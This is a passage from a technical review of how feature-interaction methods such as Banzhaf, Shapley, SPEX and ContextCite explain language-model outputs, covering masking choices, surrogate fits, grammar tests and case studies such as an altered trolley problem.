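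An analyst can at least retest the strongest pairs with other masks. Testing the top 20 within the full text takes 60 masked texts per mask, so testing them with deletion, an underscore and one natural replacement takes 181 queries, including one for the original text. If a pair's interaction changes sign between masks, the analyst should name the mask when reporting it.

### Training on masked text

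Masked text is no longer out of distribution if the model is trained on it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and nearly eliminated the differences between masks. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The retraining also changed the explanations. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The average reduction was 55.8 points for the ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Much of the apparent importance of those words may therefore have been a reaction to unfamiliar input, although some of the difference may arise because the retrained models rely on different words.

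BERT-like models are pretrained with only about 12% to 15% of tokens masked, much less than most interaction methods remove, and fine-tuning may erase what they learned about the mask token. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, therefore fine-tune RoBERTa on masking rates from 0% to 100%, leaving half of each batch unmasked. They tested this on 16 classification datasets, using a statistical check of whether masked inputs produced the same kind of internal embeddings as the training data. Passing this check does not prove that there is no mismatch.

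Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs, learned from the start by reconstructing randomly masked tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens and report average benchmark results within roughly 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is evidence that training on masked text need not ruin a model's performance, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a different model.

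All of these approaches need control over the model's training, so they cannot be used on a black-box model. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews alternatives that include training a second model to imitate the first on masked inputs. An outsider could do this, but the interactions would then describe the second model rather than the original.

### Natural replacements

Replacing a word with another real word keeps the text fluent, but the analyst has to choose whether to sample the new word from a distribution that depends on the remaining words or independently of them.

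The choice can reverse an interaction. Take "raining cats and dogs", and let the output score be 1 if the model predicts heavy rain and 0 otherwise. Suppose a replacement model that uses the remaining words restores "dogs" after "raining cats and", and also restores "cats" if only that word is missing. With both missing, it writes "raining here and there". The scores are 1 for the original, 1 with either word replaced and 0 with both replaced, so the interaction is

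1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

Replacing the words independently produces phrases like "raining cats and tables", which score 0 whether one word is replaced or both. The interaction is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The first result indicates redundancy because either word can be guessed from the other, while this one indicates synergy because the idiom needs both words.

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* sets out the arguments for choosing replacements that fit the remaining words and for choosing them independently. Replacements that fit keep the input closer to real text. Independent replacements break the statistical link between the removed word and the rest, which is what an experimenter intervening on one word would want. Independent replacement is better for finding out which words the model itself combines, but it produces odd sentences, so part of the original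 problem of unrealistic input returns. A mask token that the model has learned to fill in has the opposite weakness, because the model may infer the hidden word from its neighbours.

Both options also need several samples per masked text, because a single replacement may add a meaning of its own. Taking ten samples instead of one requires about ten times as many queries.

### Larger features

*TabSHAP* treats a whole field, such as "Age: 50", as one feature and omits it instead of changing it to "Age: 0", so the rest of the prompt is still a valid record. Deleting whole sentences or documents from ordinary text has the same advantage, because the remaining text is usually still grammatical.

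Larger features also require fewer queries. For a passage of 100 words in five sentences, a leave-two-out test needs 16 queries if the features are sentences, compared with 5,051 if they are words. But the sentence-level test would miss interactions between words in the same sentence, such as "never" and "fails". Deleting a whole sentence can still create a new meaning. If a prompt introduces a list of claims with "The following statements are false", deleting that sentence makes the claims look true.

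### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Another remedy is to keep the mask and use less of it. A weighted Banzhaf interaction replaces the usual keep rate of one half with a rate p that the analyst chooses. For an input with n features, a context that keeps k of the others has the weight

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²⁻ᵏ

For "never" and "fails", the interaction is the pair's Möbius coefficient plus p times the triple's, which is 2 + 3p. It equals the ordinary Banzhaf value of 3.5 at p = 0.5, rises to 4.7 at p = 0.9 and approaches 5, the value in the full phrase, as p approaches 1.

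In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues use the weighted Banzhaf index to explain how models such as CLIP match images with captions. They argue for keeping each feature with a probability p above 0.5, because heavy masking makes images unrecognisable and captions ambiguous. They sample masks using the chosen p, then fit a surrogate with single-feature and pair terms to the model's outputs on the masked inputs.

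Lighter masking costs more queries, because few samples then mask both members of a pair. At p = 0.9, only 1% do. If scores lie between −1 and 1, reusing m samples for every pair gives each estimate a variance of at most

1 / (m × p² × (1 − p)²)

| Keep rate p | Average number of words masked out of 100 | Chance that 18 particular words all remain | Queries for a standard error of 0.1, worst case |
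|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.0004% | 1,600 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1.8% | 3,910 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15% | 12,350 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 40% | 44,320 |

The third column shows the 20-feature rule, which ordinary Banzhaf scores almost never reveal. With p = 0.9, the other 18 features are all present in 15% of contexts, so the index can detect the rule.

Baniecki and colleagues reduce the computation needed by encoding masked images and masked captions separately and then comparing every image with every caption. One hundred of each give 10,000 scores. This method can't be used on a chatbot, because a chatbot processes its prompt as a whole.

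A high keep rate also hides redundancy among copies of a fact. If any one of three documents is enough for a score of 1, two of them interact only when the third is masked. Their average interaction is therefore −0.5 at a keep rate of p = 0.5 but only −0.1 at p = 0.9. For BERT, a keep rate of about 0.85 would match the amount of masking in its original training. There is no comparable rate for decoder-only models. Masking fewer features also doesn't fix a poorly chosen mask, since a single deletion can turn "Age: 50" into "Age: 0".

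## Whether pairs are needed and whether they are enough

Scoring only single features avoids much of this work. With coin-flip masks, a single-feature Banzhaf score needs at most 400 queries to reach a standard error of 0.1, compared with 1,600 for a pair. Single-feature scores are also easier to read. A prompt with 98 sentences has 98 of them but 4,753 pairs, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse.

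### A sparse linear surrogate over sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence that single-feature scores can be enough. Its method explains an answer that a model generated from a supplied text. It deletes each sentence of the text with probability one half, records the log-odds of the original answer, and repeats this with new random deletions. The LASSO then fits one weight per sentence, and these weights are the scores.

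In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. A surrogate fitted to 32 queries predicted the model's log-odds well on random masks. Leave-one-out would have taken 99 queries and leave-two-out 4,852. The log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of two important sentences were present. The effect of removing both sentences was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each, so a pairwise method would have estimated almost no interaction between them.

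Such a small number of queries can determine 98 weights only if most of the weights are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on news summaries and on answers to questions. They called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. Usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long texts.

Using the log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, makes additive effects more likely. So does using whole sentences as features, which hides interactions within a sentence.

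Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One of their measures is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the kept sentences and the probability of the answer. This correlation can be high even when an interaction is strong. Suppose either of two documents is enough for an answer, so that the answer's probability is 0 with neither document and 1 otherwise. If the two documents get equal scores, the rank correlation across the four possible subsets is 0.82, although the interaction is −1. The best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.67. Both figures are the same if the answer needs both documents, which makes the interaction +1. A fairly good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that features do not interact.

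### How much interactions improve the predictions

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with two linear methods, LIME and Banzhaf values, using the same number of masks for each. The table shows R² on new masks for several groups of inputs. DROP is the dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic.

| Task and input length | Better linear method | SPEX | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
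| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Including interactions improved the predictions in every group, but the gain was small for the longer DROP passages. At 256 to 511 words, SPEX gained 0.04 using at least 35,328 queries per passage. The linear methods were given the same masks but could have used far fewer, so their advantage in query count is larger than the table shows.

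SHAP did much worse than either linear method. Its R² on reviews of 64 to 127 words was −1.17, so always predicting the average score would have been more accurate. Shapley values are designed to add up to the score of the full text, not to predict the scores of half-masked texts, so this result is not evidence against single-feature scores in general.

Part of the gain on HotpotQA may come from the scoring scale. Kang and colleagues asked the model for very short answers and scored them by average log-probability per token, a scale that can create interactions that are absent in log-odds. Rescoring the same answers in log-odds would show how much of the gain remains.

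Butler and colleagues used the LASSO as their linear baseline, so their experiments are a closer test of ContextCite's approach. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the LASSO on average. As the number of queries grew, the LASSO's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising. This would be expected if interactions matter, because a linear surrogate cannot represent a joint effect, however many queries are used.

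SPEX matched the LASSO's R² only at the largest budgets. It also did poorly in a removal test, where each method selected the features whose removal it predicted would change the output most. With 8 × n × log₂ n queries, SPEX beat the LASSO on film reviews but not on HotpotQA, DROP or image captions. ProxySPEX, which also estimates interactions, beat the LASSO on all four tasks with the same number of queries, so SPEX's weakness was in how it estimated interactions from so few queries, not in using them.

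These comparisons use small models. The reviews use DistilBERT, and the generated answers in the SPEX experiments use a compressed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the same two tasks, Butler and colleagues name Llama models with 8 billion parameters in their main text but the 3-billion-parameter model in their appendix. None of the R² comparisons covers a recent frontier model.

The evidence from commercial models is less direct. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, measured how adjectives in an instruction affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions in models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini. Scoring 100 adjectives individually took 57,000 calls per model, while an interaction study of only five adjectives took 142,500. In 9 of 25 cases, an adjective's average effect changed sign when the instruction asked the model to play an expert with that quality, so a single score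 can depend heavily on the surrounding words. Malmqvist also reports strong interactions between adjectives and discusses correlations between their scores across questions. Such correlations don't measure a joint effect, because two words can help on the same questions and still have additive effects.

### Third- and fourth-order terms

Interactions can be useful even when pairs alone are not enough. For short inputs, Kang and colleagues could also fit Faith-Banzhaf surrogates with all sets of up to two, three or four features. In the table, order one is the ordinary Banzhaf value, and a dash means they did not compute the surrogate at that length.

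| Inputs | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
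| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.57 |

The shortest inputs are the most informative because their estimation error should be small. With 15 features, a fourth-order surrogate has 1,941 coefficients, and Kang and colleagues fitted it to more than 20,000 masks. They also show that a Faith-Banzhaf surrogate of a given order is the Fourier expansion restricted to sets no larger than that order, so its R² is roughly the share of the variance that belongs to those sets.

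For DistilBERT's sentiment scores on film reviews of 8 to 15 words, single words account for about 84% of the variance and pairs for another 12%, so pairs are nearly enough. For HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, single sentences account for 38%, pairs for 25%, triples for 14% and sets of four for 7%. The remaining 16% must come from larger sets or from estimation error.

That remainder is surprising, because Kang and colleagues say every HotpotQA question can be answered from at most three sentences. A rule that requires three particular sentences has a Fourier coefficient of zero for every larger set. The larger interactions could come from repeated facts, the ceiling on log-probability or the model's behavior on heavily masked text. They may also be common outside this dataset, since SPEX detected a fourth-order interaction in GPT-4o mini's answer to a modified trolley problem.

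On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 63 sentences, pairs alone predicted the outputs about as well as SPEX did. Third-order Faith-Banzhaf, which includes triples, beat SPEX on inputs of 16 to 31 sentences. When an input is short enough to list every pair and triple, an analyst can therefore fit a regression on the pairs and check whether adding triples improves its predictions. An input with 100 features already has 161,700 triples.

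The choice of index matters as much as the order. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, second-order Faith-Shap had an R² of −19.14, compared with 0.63 for second-order Faith-Banzhaf. Faith-Shap's regression gives more weight to nearly complete and nearly empty texts, so its predictions for half-masked texts can be very poor.

### Three features whose pairwise interactions average to zero

Parity is an extreme case in which pairwise averages miss the features' effect entirely. Suppose three features matter and the output score is 1 if an odd number of them are kept, and 0 otherwise. Three negations could produce this pattern if each reversed the meaning of the sentence.

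With the third feature masked, any two of them have an interaction of

0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

With the third kept, it is

1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2

The average is zero, so the Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap interactions of every pair are zero. The Banzhaf values of the single features are also zero, because adding a feature raises the score by 1 in two contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other two. Even with terms for all single features and pairs, the best surrogate for equally likely masks predicts 0.5 for every kept set, so its R² is 0.

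The same thing happens in a longer text. The only nonzero Fourier coefficient of three-feature parity, besides the constant, is that of the triple. This coefficient contributes nothing to any pair's Banzhaf or Shapley interaction under the conversion formulas of Kang and colleagues.

Methods that examine particular contexts do find these pairs. Leave-two-out gives +2 and Archipelago gives a strength of 4.

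Parity over many features is probably rare in language models. Butler and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that transformers are biased towards functions built from small sets of features. But a set of three features is still small, so this work does not rule out the example above.

### The proof that transformers are not additive

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that single-feature scores are wrong for transformers in principle. They prove that, except in trivial cases, a one-layer transformer without positional information cannot compute its output by adding up a fixed weight for each token.

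The proof compares texts that repeat one token. If "great" has a weight of 2, an additive model adds 2 for one copy, 4 for two and 6 for three. A transformer's attention mechanism instead takes a weighted average of vectors that represent the tokens. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are, so the output does not change with the number of copies. Leemann and colleagues report that, in their experiments, adding position information did not change this conclusion.

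The theorem rules out exact additivity across texts of different lengths, but a linear surrogate only has to approximate the model on masked versions of one text. For example, a model might score a text by averaging its words' values. If a text has two words with a value of 3 each and one neutral word with a value of 0, the score is 2 with both words, 1.5 after deleting either one and 0 after deleting both, so the interaction is −1. With 98 neutral words instead of one, each of the two words adds about 0.03 and the interaction is only about −0.0006. If the analyst replaces words with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting them, the length stays fixed and the effects in this model are exactly additive.

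LIME's additive explanations had an R² of 0.83 on the shortest film reviews, so Leemann and colleagues go too far in concluding that additive explanations cannot describe transformers accurately. Models that give a few words most of the attention will be less additive than the averaging model, but the size of the difference has to be measured.

The same reasoning counts against pairs. Suppose a surrogate gives each copy of a word the weight w and each pair of copies the weight J. One and two copies must have the same score, so w = 2w + J and J = −w. Three copies then add 3w + 3J = 0 instead of w. The proof therefore gives no reason to stop at pairs. Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token one score for its own effect and another for its weight when the model combines it with other tokens. This allows interactions without a separate coefficient for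 every pair.

### All 32 combinations of five prompt components

With only five features, an analyst can measure every kept set and calculate every interaction directly. Liu (2026) did this in *More Is Not Always Better* for five blocks of instructions in an AI agent's prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The output score was the average overlap (F₁) between the agent's answers and the correct ones on 100 HotpotQA questions, so the interactions describe average performance rather than the response to one input.

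For Llama-3.1-8B, a surrogate with only single components had an R² of 0.916, and adding all ten pairs raised it to 0.937. Liu then left out each combination in turn and predicted it from the other 31, and R² fell to 0.872 for the single-component surrogate and 0.748 for the pairwise one. Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive.

This conclusion depends heavily on the tool-use block, which includes the command for submitting an answer. The average score was 0.204 with the block and 0.043 without it, and this difference accounts for 86% of the variance across the 32 combinations. The following shares come from Liu's published scores. The last column is for 16 scores of random noise.

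| Share of variance | 8B, all 32 | 8B, 16 with tool use | 70B, 16 with tool use | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single components | 91.6% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Pairs | 2.1% | 40.6% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| Triples | 4.9% | 22.8% | 17.4% | 26.7% |
| Larger sets | 1.4% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 6.7% |

Among agents that could submit an answer, single components explain little more than a third of the variance. But random noise would give similar shares, so these scores are weak evidence of interactions. In the leave-one-out test, the pair terms do not help predict an unmeasured combination, but the interactions could still be real. The pairwise surrogate fits 16 coefficients to 32 scores, and because the design is balanced, its error on a left-out combination is exactly twice its error in the full fit.

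Liu repeated some of the 8B combinations with ten random seeds, so we can check three pairs with tool use as the only context.

| Pair | One run | Mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning and reflection | +0.126 | +0.045 |
| Memory and reflection | +0.096 | +0.006 |
| Planning and structured reasoning | +0.010 | −0.023 |

All three values fell, largely because tool use alone had scored unusually well in the first run and its score is added in each second difference. If the errors are independent, the +0.045 estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, so even this interaction is uncertain.

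Liu also reports a three-way Möbius coefficient of +0.175 for tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, the largest interaction in the study. Its 95% confidence interval runs from +0.004 to +0.352, and Liu calls the result exploratory. The coefficient falls to +0.09 when it is calculated using the ten-run means where they exist.

Liu argues that interactions matter in practice because adding components one at a time can miss the best combination. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, tool use alone scored 0.220, while tool use with structured reasoning and reflection scored 0.430. According to Liu, a step-by-step search would stop at tool use because every single addition lowers the score. But Liu's table gives 0.330 for tool use with reflection, so the search would continue past tool use.

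## Whether the estimated interactions reflect how the model works

Researchers have judged estimated interactions by how well they predict scores on new masks, how well they match human judgement or grammar, and whether they match what the model computes. Interactions that pass one of these tests may fail another. For example, a surrogate can predict masked outputs well and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

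Suppose two programs each score 1 if a prompt contains both document A and document B, and 0 otherwise. One checks for A and then for B, while the other counts the documents and checks whether there are two. The programs give the same score whichever documents are masked, so every masking method assigns them the same interaction of +1 and predicts both perfectly. Masking can therefore show which parts of the input jointly affect the output, but not the steps that produce the output.

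Agreement with human judgement can mislead too. In the earlier sentences about a guitar on a stage and a banjo on the floor, a classifier that compared "stage" with "floor" would also predict a contradiction. An explanation that attributed the prediction to the two instruments would look sensible but be wrong about that classifier.

These differences are easy to miss because papers use "faithfulness" in more than one sense. Kang and colleagues use it for R². Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema, in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, use it for how well an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, rather than how plausible it seems to a researcher.

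### Models trained on a known grammar

Checking an explanation against the model itself requires a model whose rules are known, such as the small networks in the artificial-language test mentioned earlier. Jumelet and Zuidema trained these networks to tell well-formed strings from strings with one symbol changed, until the networks made no errors. They call such a network a grey box because one can be confident about which symbols it relies on without knowing how it processes them. They published results for an LSTM and report similar results for transformers.

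A method scores 1 if each symbol always interacts most strongly with its true partner, and 0 if that interaction is always the weakest.

In the language whose first two symbols must match, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 and Shapley–Taylor 0.83 when zeros replaced the removed symbols. Both scored 1.00 when the replacements came from other strings, whether well-formed or not.

The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". The network has to track which bracket closes which, often across a long gap.

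| Method | Zeros | The other type of bracket | Replacements sampled to fit the kept symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation (both symbols removed) | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – |
| Integrated Hessians (needs gradients) | 0.591 | 0.837 | – |

Swapping bracket types works for the two Shapley indices because it gives matching brackets a stronger interaction than brackets from different pairs. Let the score be 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise. In "([])", changing only the first or only the last bracket to a square one breaks the string, but changing both gives "[[]]", which is well-formed. With the other brackets unchanged, the interaction of this matching pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets from different pairs, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. After averaging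 over all contexts, the matching pair's interaction is still at least twice as strong.

This is good evidence that a method with access only to outputs can recover a rule the model uses. But the same index scored 1.000 with swapped brackets and 0.555 with zeros, which is barely better than a random ranking. Someone who didn't already know the grammar would have no reason to choose the swap, and Jumelet and Zuidema say it is unclear what its equivalent would be in natural language. Sampled replacements are more promising because they need only examples of the language.

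Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to find the correct interactions. That is too strong, since each scored 1.00 on the simpler language with one choice of replacements. Archipelago was also at a disadvantage because the test used its group attribution instead of the second differences it uses to detect pairs.

They then tested natural text, using a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. Nobody knows which rules this model uses, so they compared its estimated interactions with a parser's analysis, in which each word depends on a parent word. For example, "the" depends on "dog" in "the dog". The sentences had at most 14 tokens.

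The best result was 0.757, for group ablation with padding tokens. The settings that worked on brackets were not the ones that worked on RoBERTa. Zeros were a poor choice for brackets but among the best for RoBERTa. Group ablation scored 0.938 on brackets when it drew all the missing symbols together from the training data, while the corresponding method scored 0.491 on English sentences. Either the methods' reliability depends on the task, or RoBERTa uses these grammatical links less than expected. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem and leave it open.

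A high score on this last test would also be ambiguous. Agreement with the parser correlated at only 0.14 with the model's acceptability prediction, which gives little reason to think that the extracted structure drove the model's judgements.

A test between these two extremes would use language-like text with a known grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* describes how to generate such text from a very large probabilistic grammar derived from a natural corpus. The models' training text would then be closer to English in its variety, but the experimenter would still know the rules that generated every sentence.

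### Word distance, idioms and syntax in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi and colleagues asked whether interactions follow linguistic structure in models trained on ordinary text. (A later version of their paper is *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025).) They took passages of up to 50 tokens from Wikipedia and measured how two tokens jointly affect the prediction of a third:

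strength(i, j) = ‖p(N) − p(N without i) − p(N without j) + p(N without i and j)‖ / ‖p(N)‖

Here p is the vector of probabilities that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Singhvi and colleagues name the measure after the Shapley–Taylor index, but this formula uses only the four outputs of a leave-two-out test and doesn't average over contexts. A length is never negative, so the measure can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. It also needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which the commercial services described earlier don't return.

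Distance had the largest effect on interaction strength. In both GPT-2 and BERT, interactions weakened steadily as the distance between the two tokens grew and as the pair got farther from the predicted token. At short distances, they were much stronger in GPT-2 than in BERT. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant text more like an unordered collection of words.

Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, so a method that only detects closeness could appear to detect grammar. Singhvi and colleagues controlled for this by comparing pairs with the same separation and the same distance to the predicted token. The RoBERTa scores above are harder to interpret, because a ranking that just favoured adjacent words would probably also beat 0.5.

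Within these groups, they counted the grammatical links between the two words in a parser's analysis and correlated the count with the interaction strength. Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so grammatically closer words interact more. If there were no relation, about half of the significant correlations should have been positive, so this is good evidence of some link to syntax. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for words far apart, though the padding token used as a mask may explain part of the difference.

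The results for idioms were more mixed. The meaning of an expression like "break a leg" doesn't follow from its separate words, so one would expect strong interactions between them. BERT showed strong interactions at all distances, most clearly when the predicted token was near. GPT-2 showed them mainly when the two words were far apart and the predicted token was distant.

In BERT, by contrast, pieces of a single word interacted more weakly than other pairs. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that such pieces are easy to predict from context. This would explain the weak interactions only if the surrounding words are enough to predict each piece without the other. If the model could predict each piece only from the other, masking both would do far more damage than masking either one, and the interaction would be large. Interaction strength therefore doesn't simply measure how closely two pieces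 of text belong together.

Both this study and the grammar test are early work on small models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Trends averaged over many pairs are also weak evidence that the strongest interaction estimated for a particular prompt is real.

### Metaphors and the meaning of a positive interaction

Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, gave small chat models 1,500 sentence pairs in which the second sentence was metaphorical. The models had to decide whether the first sentence entailed or contradicted the second. Some prompts also included the metaphor's source domain (the concept it borrows from), its target domain (what it describes), or an explanation.

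Sengupta and colleagues tested five models but computed the interactions only for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, because the other three required too much computation. They used at most nine phrases plus the three additions as features to keep the calculation exact. Even with this limit, processing a quarter of the data took about 40 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

In one example, the first sentence says that a faculty meeting was highly aggressive and the second that it was a war. "A war" and its source domain, "conflict/violence", had high Shapley values in Mistral's correct answer. Sengupta and colleagues take such values as evidence that the model projects one concept onto another, much as people do, instead of imitating patterns. But a model that had only learned to associate "war" and "conflict" with "aggressive" could produce the same values, so their agreement with a theory of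 metaphor is not enough to show that the model reasons that way.

They also measured how the additions affected the F₁ score over the whole dataset. The interactions below are calculated from their published scores for prompts without the explanation.

| Model and prompt | Neither domain | Source only | Target only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no worked examples | 0.632 | 0.547 | 0.681 | 0.643 | +0.047 |
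| Mistral, ten worked examples | 0.784 | 0.689 | 0.766 | 0.739 | +0.068 |
| Llama, no worked examples | 0.654 | 0.648 | 0.652 | 0.645 | −0.001 |
| Llama, ten worked examples | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.711 | 0.676 | +0.011 |

Sengupta and colleagues interpret a positive interaction as extra information the model gains from having both components. The largest value in the table doesn't fit this reading. With ten examples, the two domains together lower Mistral's score from 0.784 to 0.739. The interaction is positive because this drop is smaller than the one their separate effects add up to. Adding the explanation to the prompt changes the interaction from +0.068 to −0.009, so its sign depends on what else is in the prompt.

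### Sentences that human annotators marked

HotpotQA offers a more concrete human standard, because annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. For each of the ten strongest interactions, Kang and colleagues calculated the share of its sentences that annotators had marked, then averaged the ten shares. An interaction between one marked and one unmarked sentence scores 1/2.

SPEX did better than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap with terms for up to three sentences. Kang and colleagues report a lead of 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 queries, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504. Their chart of the rates only goes up to about 30%, so annotators had apparently not marked most of the sentences in the top interactions.

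The measure also gives full credit to a single marked sentence, since SPEX's list can include one-sentence sets. A list of well-chosen single sentences could therefore score well without identifying any joint effect. A stricter measure would count only sets with two or more sentences and require them to include every marked sentence.

One example does show a joint effect. The question was which day a magazine comes out, given only that the magazine had nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. Answering requires linking the nomination to *TV Choice* and then finding that the magazine goes on sale on Tuesdays. SPEX's strongest three-way interaction among the 128 sentences consisted of exactly the three marked ones. There are 341,376 possible sets of three, so a match by chance is very unlikely.

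This is stronger evidence than the average rate, but Kang and colleagues chose the example. A mismatch in another example isn't necessarily an error, because the annotators marked what a reader needs. A language model may have learned part of the answer in training, or may get the same fact from an unmarked sentence, and a correct explanation would then differ from the annotations.

### The altered trolley problem

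An analyst can also test an interaction by changing the words involved and running the model again. Kang and colleagues did this with a modified version of the trolley problem, as did some of the same researchers in a later article. In the original moral dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a trolley away from five people and towards one.

In the altered version, the trolley is already heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was "true" or "false". The answer is clearly "true", but GPT-4o mini chose "false" 92.1% of the time.

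Kang and colleagues masked words and recorded the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are central to the original trolley problem, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

In their later article, Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

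This result is better evidence than a high R². R² measures how well a surrogate predicts the model's outputs on masked text, the same kind of text it was fitted to, so a surrogate can score well by learning how the model responds to blanks. The rewritten problem is ordinary text without blanks. The explanation identified particular words, and changing them could easily have left the answer the same. The test also measures whether the model answers correctly, which is what matters to a user.

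The reported edits don't establish that the four words interact. We can treat the two "trolleys" as one feature and "pulling" with "lever" as the other. The failure rate is about 92% with the original words, roughly the same with only the two "trolleys" replaced, and close to zero with all four words replaced. Testing for an interaction also requires the failure rate with only "pulling" and "lever" replaced, which isn't reported.

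If that rate is also close to zero, the interaction in failure rate is about

0.92 − 0.92 − 0 + 0 = 0

and "pulling" and "lever" account for the whole error. If the rate stays at 92%, the interaction is about

0.92 − 0.92 − 0.92 + 0 = −0.92

and either group of words is enough to cause the error. Neither result looks like a rule that needs all four words, because replacing the trolleys would then have prevented the error. Such a rule could still exist if "tram" has much the same effect on the model as "trolley", or if replacing the trolleys moved the log-probabilities without changing the answer.

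A control is also needed. The model may fail because the text closely resembles a puzzle it has seen many times, in which case replacing any four content words could help. Replacing "runaway", "track", "switch" and "direction" would test this. Butler and colleagues don't report such a comparison or the number of runs behind their figures.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed the same problem almost as often, with 11.8% correct answers in 1,000 runs, but different words were responsible. SPEX found a negative interaction between the opening "A" and "trolley", and another large interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Many words in the final sentence, about muscle strain, also had negative individual effects. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This supports the finding that the sentence misleads Llama, but it can't confirm the interaction among the three words, because deleting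 the sentence removes its words' individual effects along with their interactions.

The two models' results also show why an edit's success on one model doesn't reliably predict its success on another. For GPT-4o mini, SHAP had indicated that the final sentence helped.

### Interactions under equivalent prompts

If an interaction is part of how a model processes a question, it should remain when the formatting changes. Ruiyang Qin and colleagues tested this on 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*.

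Qin and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks and put each one into five templates that differed only in formatting. The words of the question and its options were the features, while the template stayed in place as background. The output was the log-odds of the correct answer. For each template, they extracted the AND and OR interactions and divided them by the size of the largest. They then compared every interaction that exceeded 0.1 under at least one of two templates.

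For a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed between two templates (0.62 and 0.61). But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from +0.52 to −0.06.

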